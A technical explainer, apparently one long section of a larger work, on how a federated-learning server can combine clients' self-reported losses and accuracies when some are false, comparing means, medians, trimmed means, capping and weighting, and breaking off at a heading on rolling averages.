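# Combining clients' performance reports in federated learning when some reports are false: medians, rolling averages and their limits

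## What clients report and what a false report can do

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stay with the participants, called clients. A central computer, the server, keeps the shared model. The clients may be a handful of hospitals or banks, each with a large database, or millions of phones, each storing what one person has typed.

Training runs in rounds. The server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each client trains the model further on its own data and sends back the changed parameters, called its update. The server then averages the updates into a new shared model. The standard rule, federated averaging (FedAvg), weights each update in proportion to the size of the client's dataset. Training ends after a fixed number of rounds or once the model reaches a performance threshold (European Union, 2025, *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*).

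Large systems use only a sample of their clients in any round. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system for Android phones, which at the time reached about ten million active devices a day. Tens of thousands of phones may be available within one time window, but the server picks only a few hundred because larger rounds brought little extra progress. In some rounds, the phones do no training and only measure how well the model does on examples it has not trained on, then send back the result.

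### Loss, accuracy and how servers combine them

Clients usually report an accuracy or a loss. Accuracy is the share of examples that the model classifies correctly. Loss is a penalty that grows as the predictions get worse, and training tries to reduce it. For classification, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, averaged over the examples. A model that typically gives the right answer a probability of 37% has a loss of about 1, and a perfect model has a loss of 0. Accuracy must lie between 0 and 1, but loss has no upper limit, so a client that invents its results can report an arbitrarily large loss.

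In a round, the server samples clients, called evaluators, to measure the model. Each evaluator sends back a report, which is a single performance number (loss or accuracy). A report is false if it differs from what the client's honest evaluation would have given.

To get one figure for the whole federation, the server usually averages the clients' reports. Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026), in *FLAM*, found that some studies weight each client by its number of examples while others weight all clients equally. Weighting accuracy by examples gives exactly the figure that pooling all the data would give, because the counts of correct predictions and of examples add up across clients. The same is true of a loss averaged over examples, but not of several other metrics. In experiments with four participants, the averaged R² score (the share of variance that a model explains) was off by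 up to 0.26, and one averaged version of precision by up to 0.39. Averaging can therefore give a wrong figure for such metrics even when every report is honest.

Plain averaging is also the norm for the updates. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, surveyed fourteen federated-learning platforms from industry and academia and listed an explicit safeguard against malicious clients for only three. For its metrics, Google's system summarised the phones' reports using approximate order statistics, a family of summaries that includes the median, as well as the mean.

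### Why the server cannot check a report

To verify a report, the server would have to repeat the evaluation on the client's data, which federated learning is designed to keep away from the server. In *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Soltani, Zhou and colleagues (2023) list this among the field's open problems, since a server that leaves evaluation to clients can hardly guarantee that they return genuine results. The European Union's briefing adds that nobody can compare one client's data with another's, and that even a source's credibility may be hard to establish.

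The server can compare the reports with each other, but a report that stands out may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data. One hospital may see mostly routine cases and another mostly rare ones, so the same model has a low loss at the first and a high loss at the second. Client datasets that differ in their mix of classes or in difficulty are called skewed, or non-IID in the papers.

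Phones in Google's system use Android's remote attestation to show that the device and the app are genuine, which gives some protection against compromised devices. Attestation does not stop somebody from using a genuine phone to manipulate the model, a problem that Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged but did not solve.

### What the server decides on the strength of reports

Servers use reports to judge the shared model and to judge the clients themselves.

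Judging the model includes deciding when to stop training, as well as the decisions Stricker and colleagues list about deployment, retraining and changes to the architecture. It also includes tuning. Engineers using Google's system could define a group of tasks to try different learning rates, and compare the models through evaluation rounds on the phones. Another use is rollback, in which the server discards the latest model and restores an earlier approved one. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence against hidden backdoors in the model. In each round, a fresh random set of clients judges whether the new model looks clean or poisoned, and the server discards it if enough of them object. *CoSIFL* (2025) lets clients raise an alarm about the shared model. The server checks whether the alarm is false by comparing the accuracy of those clients' own models with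 that of the silent clients' models.

A server that judges clients looks at each report separately. It may use the size of the reported loss to choose who trains next, as several of the selection schemes in Soltani and colleagues' survey do. It may also use a report to set a client's weight in the average or its standing over many rounds. In the defence *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), the accuracy that a client reports feeds a trust score, which determines how much the client's update counts and whether the server expels the client. *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) describes a search that repeatedly halves the group of suspects. The server averages the updates from each half into a trial model and asks a random sample of clients for each model's loss. It continues in the half with the higher mean loss until three clients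 or a tenth of the total remain, and then excludes them. A few false reports at an early step would send the search into the wrong half.

The server can assess the model from a single summary of all the reports, such as a median or an average, without knowing which client sent which report. When it assesses a client, it has only that client's own numbers to go on, and it can use a summary across clients at most as a standard of comparison.

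### How many false reports, from whom, and in which direction

Researchers studying attacks have often assumed that 20% to 50% of clients are malicious. Chen and colleagues think this is unrealistic, because breaking into that many devices is expensive and the server's random selection of clients makes it harder to get enough malicious ones into a round. If a server randomly picks 10 of 100 clients per round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four of their own into a given round.

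Their argument concerns malicious updates, and part of it is weaker for reports. A false report takes no training, no data and hardly any computing power, so a client that exists only as an account can send one. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) puts the price of controlling 5% of a federation of roughly 3,500 clients at $179 for 179 fake clients or $17,000 for 170 compromised real ones. Attestation narrows this price gap where it is available.

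Random sampling also makes the number of false reports vary from round to round, and this makes a dishonest majority more likely in small samples. If 10% of a large population is dishonest and the server draws nine evaluators, dishonest clients make up a majority of the nine in about one round in 1,100. At 20% the rate is one round in 50, and at 30% it is one in 10. Google trained one keyboard model for 3,000 rounds. With 10% of clients dishonest, a run of that length would contain two or three rounds with a dishonest majority if the server drew nine evaluators each round, and almost certainly none if it drew several hundred.

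Whether a client can send false reports round after round also depends on how the server samples clients. Chen and colleagues calculate that a client with a 10% chance of selection in each round has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in five given consecutive rounds, which makes sustained attacks by a single client implausible. This protection disappears in a small federation. If the server draws 9 of 12 clients at random each round, a client's chance of taking part in all five rounds is about 24%.

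The survey *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) notes that dishonest clients may act alone or collude. Colluding on reports is easy, because an attacker who controls several clients only has to pick a number for each. Andreina and colleagues assume such an attacker, who controls fewer than half of the selected clients in every round.

The attacker also gains from knowing what the honest clients will send, because a false value inside the honest range is hard to single out. Chen and colleagues object to attacks that require a view of other clients' updates, since the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might miss the deadline. Forging a plausible report requires much less. The server has sent the attacker the model, and if the attacker holds any real data they can compute an honest loss and use it as a first guess at everybody else's.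 The guess improves late in training, when the model barely changes between rounds. (The 2020 survey makes the corresponding point about updates, where a client can estimate the others' combined contribution from the previous model.)

Over-reporting the loss makes a good model look bad, and the server may throw away honest work. Under-reporting it makes a damaged model look sound. For accuracy, the effects are reversed. BaFFLe has to handle both kinds of false report, which limits the voting threshold it can use. Suppose n clients vote on a model, m of them are dishonest, and the server discards the model when at least q vote against it. Then q must be larger than m, or the dishonest clients could reject a good model by themselves, and no larger than n − m, or the honest clients could not reject a bad one by themselves. With ten voters, three of them dishonest, q can be anything from 4 to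 7.

That calculation supposes that every honest client judges correctly, and with skewed data some do not. If only a share ρ of the honest clients gets it right, the condition becomes

m + (1 − ρ)(n − m) < q ≤ ρ(n − m).

For the same ten voters and ρ = 0.8, q must be greater than 4.4 and at most 5.6. Only the whole number 5 fits, because allowing for honest errors removes most of the margin for tolerating dishonest votes.

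### False reports and poisoned updates

A poisoned update is a set of parameters, often millions of them, that a client has corrupted by training on falsified data (data poisoning) or by altering the parameters directly (model poisoning). The server averages the update into the model, which damages the model without any further decision by the server. A performance report is not averaged into the model, so a false one can do harm only by influencing the server's decisions.

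*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, B and V P, 2026) defines a "loss manipulation attack", in which a client alters the training loss it reports. In the paper's experiment, five clients, one of them an attacker, trained a classifier of handwritten digits for 20 rounds. Plain FedAvg ended at an accuracy of 0.41, and the paper's defence, which gives less weight to clients whose reported losses jump or stall, ended at 0.84. But plain FedAvg does not use reported losses. If the attacker changed only the reported loss, as the paper's description suggests, FedAvg should have produced the same model as with five honest clients. The paper does not explain how false reports would lower FedAvg's accuracy, so the 0.41 is poor evidence of what they can do.

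In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025), one client misstated the size of its dataset, and the accuracy of the shared model fluctuated widely during training. FedAvg weights each client's update by its stated dataset size, so a false size directly changes that client's influence on the model. If the server also weights performance reports by number of examples, overstating the size gives the client's report more weight too, and a dishonest client can falsify both its loss and the weight that loss receives.

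Attackers can combine a poisoned update with a misleading report. In the experiments of Rahman and colleagues, malicious clients swapped the labels of their training images in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on) and trained on the result. Some of them also measured the shared model against the swapped labels, and the resulting low accuracy could give them away. Others, in a variant called "report faking", measured it against the original labels and sent the number that an honest client would have sent. That report is accurate by the definition used here, because it correctly measures the shared model, but it is misleading about the sender's conduct. Including it does no harm if the server uses the reports only to measure how good the model is.

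### FPP: a server that stakes its model on an average

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2024) presents FPP, a system in which the server uses clients' reported losses to decide whether to keep a model. FPP builds on secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' values. This protects privacy but prevents the server from inspecting individual updates for signs of poisoning, so FPP tests the resulting model instead. With the main experiment's settings, a round goes as follows.

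1. The server draws nine of the twelve clients as evaluators and sends them the current model. The draw favours clients with a high reputation, a number that starts at 1 for everybody.
2. Each evaluator measures the model's loss on its own data and returns the number.
3. The server takes the plain average of the nine losses.
4. It compares this average with γ times the value for the last approved model, where γ = 1.25. If the average is higher, the server restores the last approved model, multiplies the reputation of every client that trained in the previous round by 0.85, and draws evaluators afresh. Otherwise it approves the model, saves it, and multiplies those reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1.
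5. The six evaluators with the highest losses train the model for one pass over their data. The server averages their updates into a new model, which faces the same test at the start of the next round.

(The paper's prose compares the average with the previous round's loss, its pseudocode with that of the last approved model. The pseudocode is the more sensible version, since the loss of a discarded model would make a poor yardstick.)

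Assumpcao and Villas tested this on a synthetic classification task with six classes. With twelve honest clients, FPP and FedAvg both settled at about 80% accuracy. They then made one client an attacker that sent random noise instead of its update. FedAvg's accuracy collapsed, while FPP still reached nearly 80%, as did a trimmed mean of the updates, which discards extreme values before averaging. A median of the updates reached only about 60%. The results were similar when the attacker reversed its update to increase the loss. By the end, the attacker's reputation was near 0.05, and no honest client's had fallen below 0.85.

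These results show that rollback works against poisoned updates when clients report their losses honestly. Assumpcao and Villas tested an attacker that corrupted its updates, but not one that reported false losses. The whole defence depends on the plain average in step 3, which one sufficiently large report can push past any threshold, whereas the median of nine would stay within the range of the honest values. The reputation system offers little protection because it penalises the clients that trained in the previous round, regardless of who raised the alarm. After a false alarm, honest trainers therefore lose 15% of their reputation as well as their work. With equal reputations, any given client is among the nine evaluators in three rounds out of four.

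Under-reporting loss has a delayed effect in FPP, because the server judges the next average against the one it last approved. A dishonest client that lowers the approved average also lowers the next threshold, so an ordinary honest average may then look like a deterioration. This effect is limited because no client can credibly report a loss below 0, but there is no comparable limit on over-reporting.

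### Nine honest evaluators

A small invented example makes these effects easy to calculate, and the same figures will recur. Take a federation with FPP's settings in which the last approved model had a loss of 1.00, so that the server rolls back above 1.25. Nine honest evaluators measure the new model and report these losses:

0.80, 0.88, 0.92, 0.96, 1.00, 1.04, 1.08, 1.12, 1.20

The evaluators' losses differ because their data differ. The model typically assigns the right answer a probability of about 45% for the client with a loss of 0.80, and about 30% for the client with a loss of 1.20. The nine losses add up to 9.00, so their mean is 1.00, and the median, or middle value, is also 1.00. The new model is exactly as good as the last approved one by either measure, so the server keeps it. To make the server discard it, an attacker has to raise the sum of the nine reports above 11.25.

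## One round: mean, median and trimmed mean

The mean of a set of reports is their sum divided by their number. The median is the middle report when they are sorted by size, or the average of the two middle ones if their number is even. To compute a trimmed mean, the server discards the k highest and the k lowest reports and averages the rest. With k = 0 this is the ordinary mean, and with the largest possible k it is the median. The mean and median are therefore the two extremes of one family, as Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025) point out in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*.

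Statisticians compare such summaries by their breakdown point, the smallest share of false reports that can push the summary arbitrarily far. A single false report is enough for the mean, because a large enough number outweighs the rest of the sum. The mean's breakdown point is therefore one ninth with nine evaluators and close to zero with thousands. *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025) calls the mean "useless under adversarial contamination" for this reason. Moving the median arbitrarily far takes at least half of the reports, or five of nine. Moving a trimmed mean that far takes k + 1 false reports, where k is the number the server discards at each end.

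### One false report among nine

In the example of nine evaluators, suppose the client with an honest loss of 1.20 sends an invented number instead. The other eight losses add up to 7.80, so the false report has to exceed 3.45 to lift the sum above 11.25 (an average of 1.25) and trigger a rollback. A genuine loss of 3.45 would mean that the model typically gave the right answer a probability of about 3%. That is poor but plausible, so a server that screened only for absurd numbers might accept the report.

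The median of the nine is the fifth in order of size, and the eight honest reports are

0.80, 0.88, 0.92, 0.96, 1.00, 1.04, 1.08, 1.12.

If the false report is above 1.00, the median is 1.00. If it is below 0.96, the median is 0.96, and if it falls between the two, it is itself the median. A report of 3.45 and a report of a trillion therefore both leave the median at 1.00, the same as when every client was honest.

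Now suppose training has damaged the model, raising every honest loss by 40%. Nine honest evaluators would give a mean and a median of 1.40, and the server would roll back. If one client instead reports a loss of 0, the other eight losses add up to 10.92, so the mean is 1.21 and a server using the mean keeps the damaged model. Any report below 0.33 has this effect. The median is 1.344, well above the threshold, so a server using the median still rolls back.

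The median loses a little sensitivity. A low false report makes it 4% lower than it would be if every report were honest, so damage between 25% and 30% is no longer detected. With the mean, a report of 0 can hide damage of up to 44%.

### Why a minority cannot push the median outside the honest range

If at most k of n = 2k + 1 reports are false, the median lies between the lowest and the highest honest report, whatever the values of the false reports. The median is report k + 1 in sorted order, so k + 1 reports, including the median itself, are at least as large as the median. At most k of these are false, so at least one is honest, and the median cannot be higher than that report. By the same argument, at least one honest report is no larger than the median.

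When the number of reports is even, n = 2k, the server averages the reports at positions k and k + 1. There are k reports at or above position k + 1, so the argument works as long as at most k − 1 are false. It fails when exactly half the reports are false, because they can then fill the whole upper half of the list.

More precisely, if m clients report falsely, the median moves by at most m places in the sorted list of what everyone would honestly have reported. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) builds its error bounds on this step, applying it to averages of small groups. In the example, one dishonest client could at most move the median from 1.00 to 0.96 or 1.04. The client with the loss of 1.20 could only move it to 0.96, because its honest report is already above the median and exaggerating it does not move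 the median. If the four clients with the lowest honest losses all report something enormous, the median becomes 1.20. That is still below 1.25, so no minority can trigger a false rollback in this example.

The guarantee holds however the honest losses are distributed, but it is less useful the wider their range. If one honest client had reported a loss of 3, four dishonest clients could have moved the median to 3.

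### How far the median can move in a large federation

In a federation with hundreds of evaluators, honest reports span a wide range, so the range guarantee is weak. A better measure is the worst shift, the largest distance that a given share of false reports can move the summary. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, call it more powerful than the breakdown point, which gives only the share of false reports at which the shift becomes infinite. They add that statisticians usually neglect the worst shift because it is hard to derive. It is easy to derive for the median, however.

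Suppose that the honest losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with centre μ and standard deviation σ, and that a share ε of all reports is false. The attacker's best choice is to put every false report above the median. Everything below the median is then honest. Let x be the new median. Honest reports make up a share 1 − ε of the total, and the fraction of them that lies below x is Φ((x − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Half of all reports must lie below x, so

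(1 − ε) Φ((x − μ)/σ) = 1/2,

and therefore

x − μ = σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

*Efficiency Constrained Bias Robust Estimation of Location* (Martin and Zamar, 1991) gives the same formula. The formula assumes that the dishonest clients are a random selection whose honest losses would have looked like everybody else's. An attacker who could see the honest losses before choosing which clients to corrupt could increase the shift to σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + ε) by making the clients with the lowest losses report high ones.

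| Share of false reports | Worst shift, random dishonest clients | Worst shift, attacker picks the clients |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14σ | 0.25σ |
| 20% | 0.32σ | 0.52σ |
| 30% | 0.57σ | 0.84σ |
| 40% | 0.97σ | 1.28σ |

De Juan and Mazuelas also distinguish between an adversary who inspects the values before choosing which to discard and one who discards values at random. The random case is usually more realistic in federated learning, because an attacker controls certain accounts and cannot swap them for others after seeing the losses.

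False reports can shift the median by the full amount without being extreme. If 20% of reports are false, setting them all to any value more than 0.32σ above the honest centre shifts the median as far as making them infinite would, and more than a third of honest clients also report numbers that high.

The median protects the server only while false reports shift it by less than the server's margin, which is the gap of 0.25 between the normal loss and the rollback threshold. The nine losses in the example have a standard deviation of about 0.12. In a large federation with that spread, 40% of false reports would move the median by about 0.12, and nearly 49% would be needed to move it past the threshold. If the clients' data differed so much that the standard deviation was 0.5, 28% would be enough. The median's breakdown point of 50% is therefore an upper limit, and a much smaller share of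 false reports will mislead a server with a narrow margin or very uneven clients.

As Martin and Zamar recount, Peter Huber proved in 1964 that when honest values are normally distributed, the median has the smallest worst-case shift of any summary that moves with the data (if every report rises by 0.1, so does the summary). Chen (1998), in *A note on bias robustness of the median*, extended the result to other symmetric distributions with a single peak and showed that it can fail without symmetry. Losses are often asymmetric, since they cannot fall below 0 and a few clients may have very high ones. The median is therefore a good choice for real losses, but not provably the best.

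### Why more clients do not remove the shift

The worst shift depends on the share of false reports, not their number. Drawing ten times as many evaluators from the same population doesn't reduce it, because the server also gets ten times as many false reports.

One might still hope that some cleverer summary could use the extra reports to work out which ones are false. It cannot, and a comparison of two federations shows why. In federation A the honest losses are centred on 1.00, and in federation B on a slightly higher value, 1.00 + d. Both have the same spread σ and the same share ε of false reports. The two bell curves overlap except for a fraction 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1 of their area. In A, the dishonest clients choose their reports so as to fill in the part of B's curve that A's honest clients leave empty. In B, they fill in the part of A's curve that is missing there. They have just enough reports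 to do this when

(1 − ε)(2Φ(d/2σ) − 1) = ε.

The server then receives reports with the same distribution in both federations, however many evaluators it draws. Any single figure it computes is therefore wrong by at least d/2 in one of them. Solving the equation gives d/2 = σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), which equals the worst shift of the median. With 20% false reports, for example, nobody can tell a federation centred on 1.00 from one centred on 1.00 + 0.64σ.

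Adding evaluators reduces the ordinary sampling noise. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) restates the combined result that the median's squared error is of the order of σ²(1/n + ε²) when the fraction of false values, ε, is below a fifth. Only the first term shrinks as the number of evaluators, n, grows. With 10% false reports, the two sources of error are about equal at 80 evaluators, and beyond that the false reports contribute more. With 20% false reports, the two are equal at about 15 evaluators.

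Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved a matching limit for distributed training. If every client holds the same number of examples from the same source, no method can bring the error below the order of σ(ε + 1/√n), where σ is the spread between honest clients. In their setting, σ falls as each client gets more examples, so larger datasets reduce both terms, while additional clients reduce only the second. Larger datasets help less with performance reports from clients with skewed data. These clients' losses differ partly because they hold different kinds of data, and that part of σ remains however many examples each client has.

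### The price in noise

When everybody is honest, the median wastes information because it depends directly on only the one or two middle reports, while every report contributes to the mean. Efficiency measures this loss as the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the alternative, such as the median, on the same honest data. For large samples of normally distributed values, the median has an efficiency of 2/π, or about 64%, so a server needs 157 evaluators to get the precision that the mean achieves with 100. With nine evaluators, the median's efficiency is about 67%.

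The median's larger sampling error hardly matters for a coarse decision such as a rollback. If nine honest evaluators have a spread of 0.12, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 0.04 for the mean and 0.05 for the median, both well below the margin of 0.25. The difference matters more in finer comparisons. An engineer choosing between two learning rates may want to know the loss to within 0.01, which requires about 150 evaluators with the mean and about 230 with the median.

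Assumpcao and Villas found what looks like much greater harm from using the median to combine model updates. Even without an attacker, training with the median settled at about 60% accuracy, against 80% for FedAvg. Errors in combining updates enter the model itself, however, so the result is only weak evidence of how much harm the median does when it combines reports. Their figures may also be noisy, since the trimmed mean did about as badly as the median with no attacker and reached nearly 80% with one.

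The mean performs better under a normal distribution than it may on real losses, which can have a long upper tail, with a few honest clients far above the rest. Whether one of those clients is in the sample can then change the mean considerably. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, quantify this for distributions known only to have finite variance. If the server accepts a large error in one round out of 1,000, the error it can guarantee for the mean is proportional to √1000, or about 32. For the best robust estimators, it is proportional to √(log 2000), or less than 3. A robust summary may therefore be worth using even when every client is honest.

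### Trimmed means

Discarding the highest and lowest reports is enough to handle the single dishonest client in the example. If that client reports an enormous value, the server discards it along with the lowest honest report, 0.80, and the remaining seven average 1.00. If the client reports 0, the server discards that and the highest honest report, 1.12, and the rest average 0.954. The trimmed mean therefore stays between 0.954 and 1.00, almost as narrow a range as the median's. After the 40% deterioration, with a false report of 0, the trimmed mean is 1.336 and the server rolls back.

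This amount of trimming offers little protection against two colluding clients. Suppose that the clients with honest losses of 1.12 and 1.20 both report 2.90. The server discards only one of these reports, and the remaining seven average just over 1.25. With the plain mean, the two reports would have had to be above 2.28 to push the result past 1.25.

How much to trim therefore depends on how many false reports may turn up in one round, which varies with the draw of evaluators. The table is for a large population of clients, 10% of them dishonest, from which the server draws nine evaluators at random. The efficiencies are approximate and apply when honest losses are normally distributed.

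| Discarded at each end | False reports withstood | Rounds with more than that | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 0 | 61% | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 23% | 94% |
| 2 | 2 | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.8% | 77% |
| 4 (median) | 4 | 0.09% | 67% |

A server that rounded 10% of nine reports to one and trimmed one report at each end would be open to manipulation in almost a quarter of its rounds. With so few evaluators, the median is safer and adds little noise.

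In a large federation the share of false reports varies less between rounds, which makes a trimmed mean more attractive. Croux and Haesbroeck, in *Maxbias Curves of Robust Location Estimators based on Subranges*, recommend discarding 25% at each end, which gives an efficiency of 84% on normal data. Their formula for the worst shift gives 0.15σ with 10% false reports and 0.37σ with 20%, compared with 0.14σ and 0.32σ for the median. The trimmed mean's worst shift is about 0.55σ when the false share reaches 25%, but above 25% it suddenly has no limit, while the median's grows gradually towards infinity as the share approaches one half. Underestimating the number of dishonest clients therefore does more harm with the trimmed mean.

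Trimming exactly the expected share of false reports is not ideal either. With 10% false reports and 10% discarded at each end, the worst shift is 0.21σ, 1.5 times the median's. When all the false reports are high, the server discards them along with the lowest honest reports, so the average of the rest is too high. Trimming more than the false share reduces this error but makes the estimate somewhat less efficient.

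Yin and colleagues describe the choice similarly. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires an upper bound on the share of dishonest clients, which sets how much to trim, and too high a bound weakens the guarantee. In their theory, the trimmed mean also requires honest values to have thinner tails than the median does, but it works better when each client has few examples. In one of their experiments, 40 machines trained a classifier of handwritten digits, and two used falsified labels. Accuracy was 88.0% without the attack. With it, accuracy was 76.8% using the mean, 87.2% using the median and 86.9% using a trimmed mean that discarded 5% at each end. These figures concern model updates rather than performance reports, but they show that a few moderate false values can do damage and that the two robust summaries may perform almost equally well.

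Research since then has made the theory of trimmed means considerably sharper. Lugosi and Mendelson showed that a variant of the trimmed mean has the best possible order of error under both long tails and deliberate falsification. Oliveira and colleagues proved this for the ordinary trimmed mean, including distributions whose variance is infinite. Their error bound has one term for sampling noise and another for false values, and no method can improve on either by more than a constant factor. To get this guarantee with a failure probability of α, the server discards

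k = ⌊εn⌋ + ⌈log(4/α)⌉

reports at each end, where the brackets mean rounding down and up. With 300 evaluators, 10% false reports and α = 5%, that is 30 + 5 = 35 at each end, which leaves 230 to average. With nine evaluators and one false report the rule would give k = 6, more than there are to discard, so the theorem has nothing to offer a federation of that size. It also presupposes that the server knows ε. Oliveira and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is necessary.

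Some error remains even with unlimited data, and De Juan and Mazuelas summarise how it depends on the shape of the honest distribution. For normal data, the best achievable error is proportional to ε. If one assumes only a finite variance, it is proportional to √ε, which is much larger when ε is small. An example by Lugosi and Mendelson explains the difference. Suppose that 99% of clients have exactly the same loss, 0.5% have a loss 10σ higher and 0.5% have a loss 10σ lower. An attacker who controls the clients with high losses can make them report the common value. The mean then falls by 0.05σ and nothing in the reports looks wrong. A summary that limits the influence of the reports it receives still cannot restore the concealed losses. With normal data, 1% of false reports can move the median by only 0.013σ.

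### Capping reports

The server can move extreme reports to a limit and keep them in the average instead of discarding them. A report above the upper limit then counts as equal to that limit.

The simplest version uses a cap fixed in advance. For a classifier with six classes, like the one in FPP's experiment, a natural choice is ln 6 ≈ 1.79, the loss of a model that gives each class the same probability. With this cap, three of the nine evaluators can report infinity without pushing the mean above 1.25, if they are the three with the highest honest losses. The mean is then 1.22, and a fourth false report would raise it to 1.30. The server can still detect a real collapse, because honest losses above 1.79 count as 1.79, well over the threshold.

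An upper limit does not help against under-reporting. After the 40% deterioration, a report of 0 still brings the mean down to 1.21. A lower limit of 0.50 would raise the mean to 1.27 and reveal the deterioration, but the server would have to lower that limit as honest losses fell during training.

The server can also set the limits from the reports themselves. In Lugosi and Mendelson's version, it splits the reports into two halves, sets the limits from the first, and averages the second after capping its values at those limits. The limits cut off a fraction 8η + 12 log(4/δ)/N at each end of the first half, where η is the share of false reports, δ the permitted failure probability and N the size of each half. With 1% false reports and δ = 5%, this fraction drops below one half only when there are more than about 250 evaluators in total. With more than about 6% false reports, it stays above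 one half however many evaluators there are. The procedure is meant for proving how the error scales, and few servers could use it with these constants.

A more practical version, Huber's estimator, finds the value t at which the reports' deviations from t add up to zero, after capping each deviation at c in either direction. It too lies between the mean (c very large) and the median (c close to zero). With c = 0.2 in the nine-client example, an enormous false report gives t = 1.00 and a report of 0 gives t = 0.95.

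Martin and Zamar found that the summary with the smallest worst shift for a required efficiency is almost exactly Huber's estimator. Raising the efficiency from the median's 64% to between 90% and 95% increased the worst shift only modestly, and a worst shift 10% larger than the median's was enough for an efficiency of 85% to 90%. Croux and Haesbroeck found that Huber's estimator and the 25% trimmed mean are nearly equivalent at the same efficiency while fewer than a quarter of the values are false. When more are false, Huber's estimator does better, because its breakdown point is 50% if the server sets c from a robust measure of spread. The server has to find t by repeated approximation, but this takes little computation for a few hundred numbers. If the server sees hundreds of individual reports and the result needs to be precise, there is therefore good reason to prefer capping to the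 median.

### Why false accuracies do less harm than false losses

Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so the server can reject any report outside that range, and each of n equally weighted clients can change the mean by at most 1/n. If nine evaluators all measure an accuracy of 0.80, one of them can lower the mean to 0.71 by reporting 0 or raise it to 0.82 by reporting 1. A false report can lower a good model's mean more than it can raise it because 0.80 is further from 0 than from 1.

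These limits stop false reports from moving the mean arbitrarily far, but an attacker can still move it a lot. False reports from 20% of clients can lower an honest mean of 0.80 to 0.64. If the honest accuracies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same false reports move the median by less than 0.02. A server that judges models by accuracy still benefits from a robust summary, although less than it would with an unbounded measure.

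Switching from loss to accuracy for this reason can hide a decline in the model, because accuracy measures only whether the model's top answer was right. A model can become much less sure of its correct answers, and its loss can rise a good deal, before any of those answers becomes wrong.

### Self-reported dataset sizes

All the guarantees so far count every client equally, but many servers weight clients by their number of examples. To compute a weighted median, the server sorts the reports, adds up the weights from the lowest report upward, and takes the report at which the running total reaches half of the total weight. The earlier proof still works with weights in place of client counts, so the weighted median stays within the range of the honest reports as long as dishonest clients hold less than half of the total weight.

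But the clients report these numbers themselves, and the server cannot check them. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) calls exploiting this a weight attack. A client with little data can claim to have an ordinary amount, or one with an ordinary amount can claim to have far more.

Suppose that each of the nine evaluators has 1,000 examples, but the dishonest one claims 10,000. The other eight have 8,000 in total, so the dishonest client holds more than half of the weight, and the weighted median is whatever it reports. Without weighting, it would take five clients to control the median. The dishonest client also no longer has to report a conspicuous loss to distort the mean. With the weighted mean, a report of 1.48 is enough to trigger a rollback, whereas with the unweighted mean the report had to exceed 3.45.

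A smaller exaggeration also gives the client more influence. If it claims 3,000 examples, it can move the weighted median anywhere between 0.92 and 1.04, compared with 0.96 to 1.00 before, and the report it needs to push the weighted mean over the threshold falls to 1.99. *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* tested what happens when updates are weighted by dataset size and one client claims three times its true size. The shared model's accuracy on a standard set of small photographs fell by 2.6% to 3.8%, depending on the training algorithm. The paper proposes estimating each client's true dataset size from how its model changes during training. This method doesn't work for an evaluator that does no training and sends back only a number.

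The simplest protection is to give every client the same weight. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), on collaborations between hospitals, weights FedAvg by patient records but defines the median and the trimmed mean without weights. The summary then describes the typical client rather than the typical example, and a hospital with 100,000 patients counts the same as one with 500. Equal weights also make extra accounts more valuable to an attacker, because each one gets as much weight as any other client.

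A compromise is to cap each client's weight. If the cap is c times an ordinary client's weight, dishonest clients that all claim the maximum can control the weighted median once they make up just over 1/(1 + c) of the clients. That is just over a third for c = 2 and a quarter for c = 3, compared with half when all clients have equal weight. In a small federation of hospitals or banks, the organisers may be able to agree on dataset sizes before training starts and check them against outside records, so that clients can't choose their own weights. However, a participant that really holds more than half of the data still decides the weighted median alone.

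## Many rounds: rolling averages and running medians

A server that evaluates the model in every round builds up a series of values, and it can combine the newest with earlier ones instead of judging each round alone. Suppose that it takes the plain mean of n reports in each round, and let v_t be the mean in round t. The rolling average is the average of the last W means:

R_t = (v_t + v_{t−1} + … + v_{t−W+1})/W.

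The exponential average moves part of the way from its old value towards the newest mean:

E_t = λv_t + (1 − λ)E_{t−1},

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A mean from j rounds ago has a weight of λ(1 − λ)^j, so older rounds count for steadily less. According to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, this average dates from 1959, when Roberts introduced it for monitoring whether a process stays on target. The running median is the middle one of the last W means in order of size.

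The two averages can be compared fairly only if λ is chosen so that both smooth equally. If the means vary independently from round to round with variance s², the rolling average has variance s²/W, and the exponential average has variance λs²/(2 − λ) after many rounds. These are equal when λ = 2/(W + 1), so λ = 1/3 corresponds to a window of five rounds.

### One false report in one round

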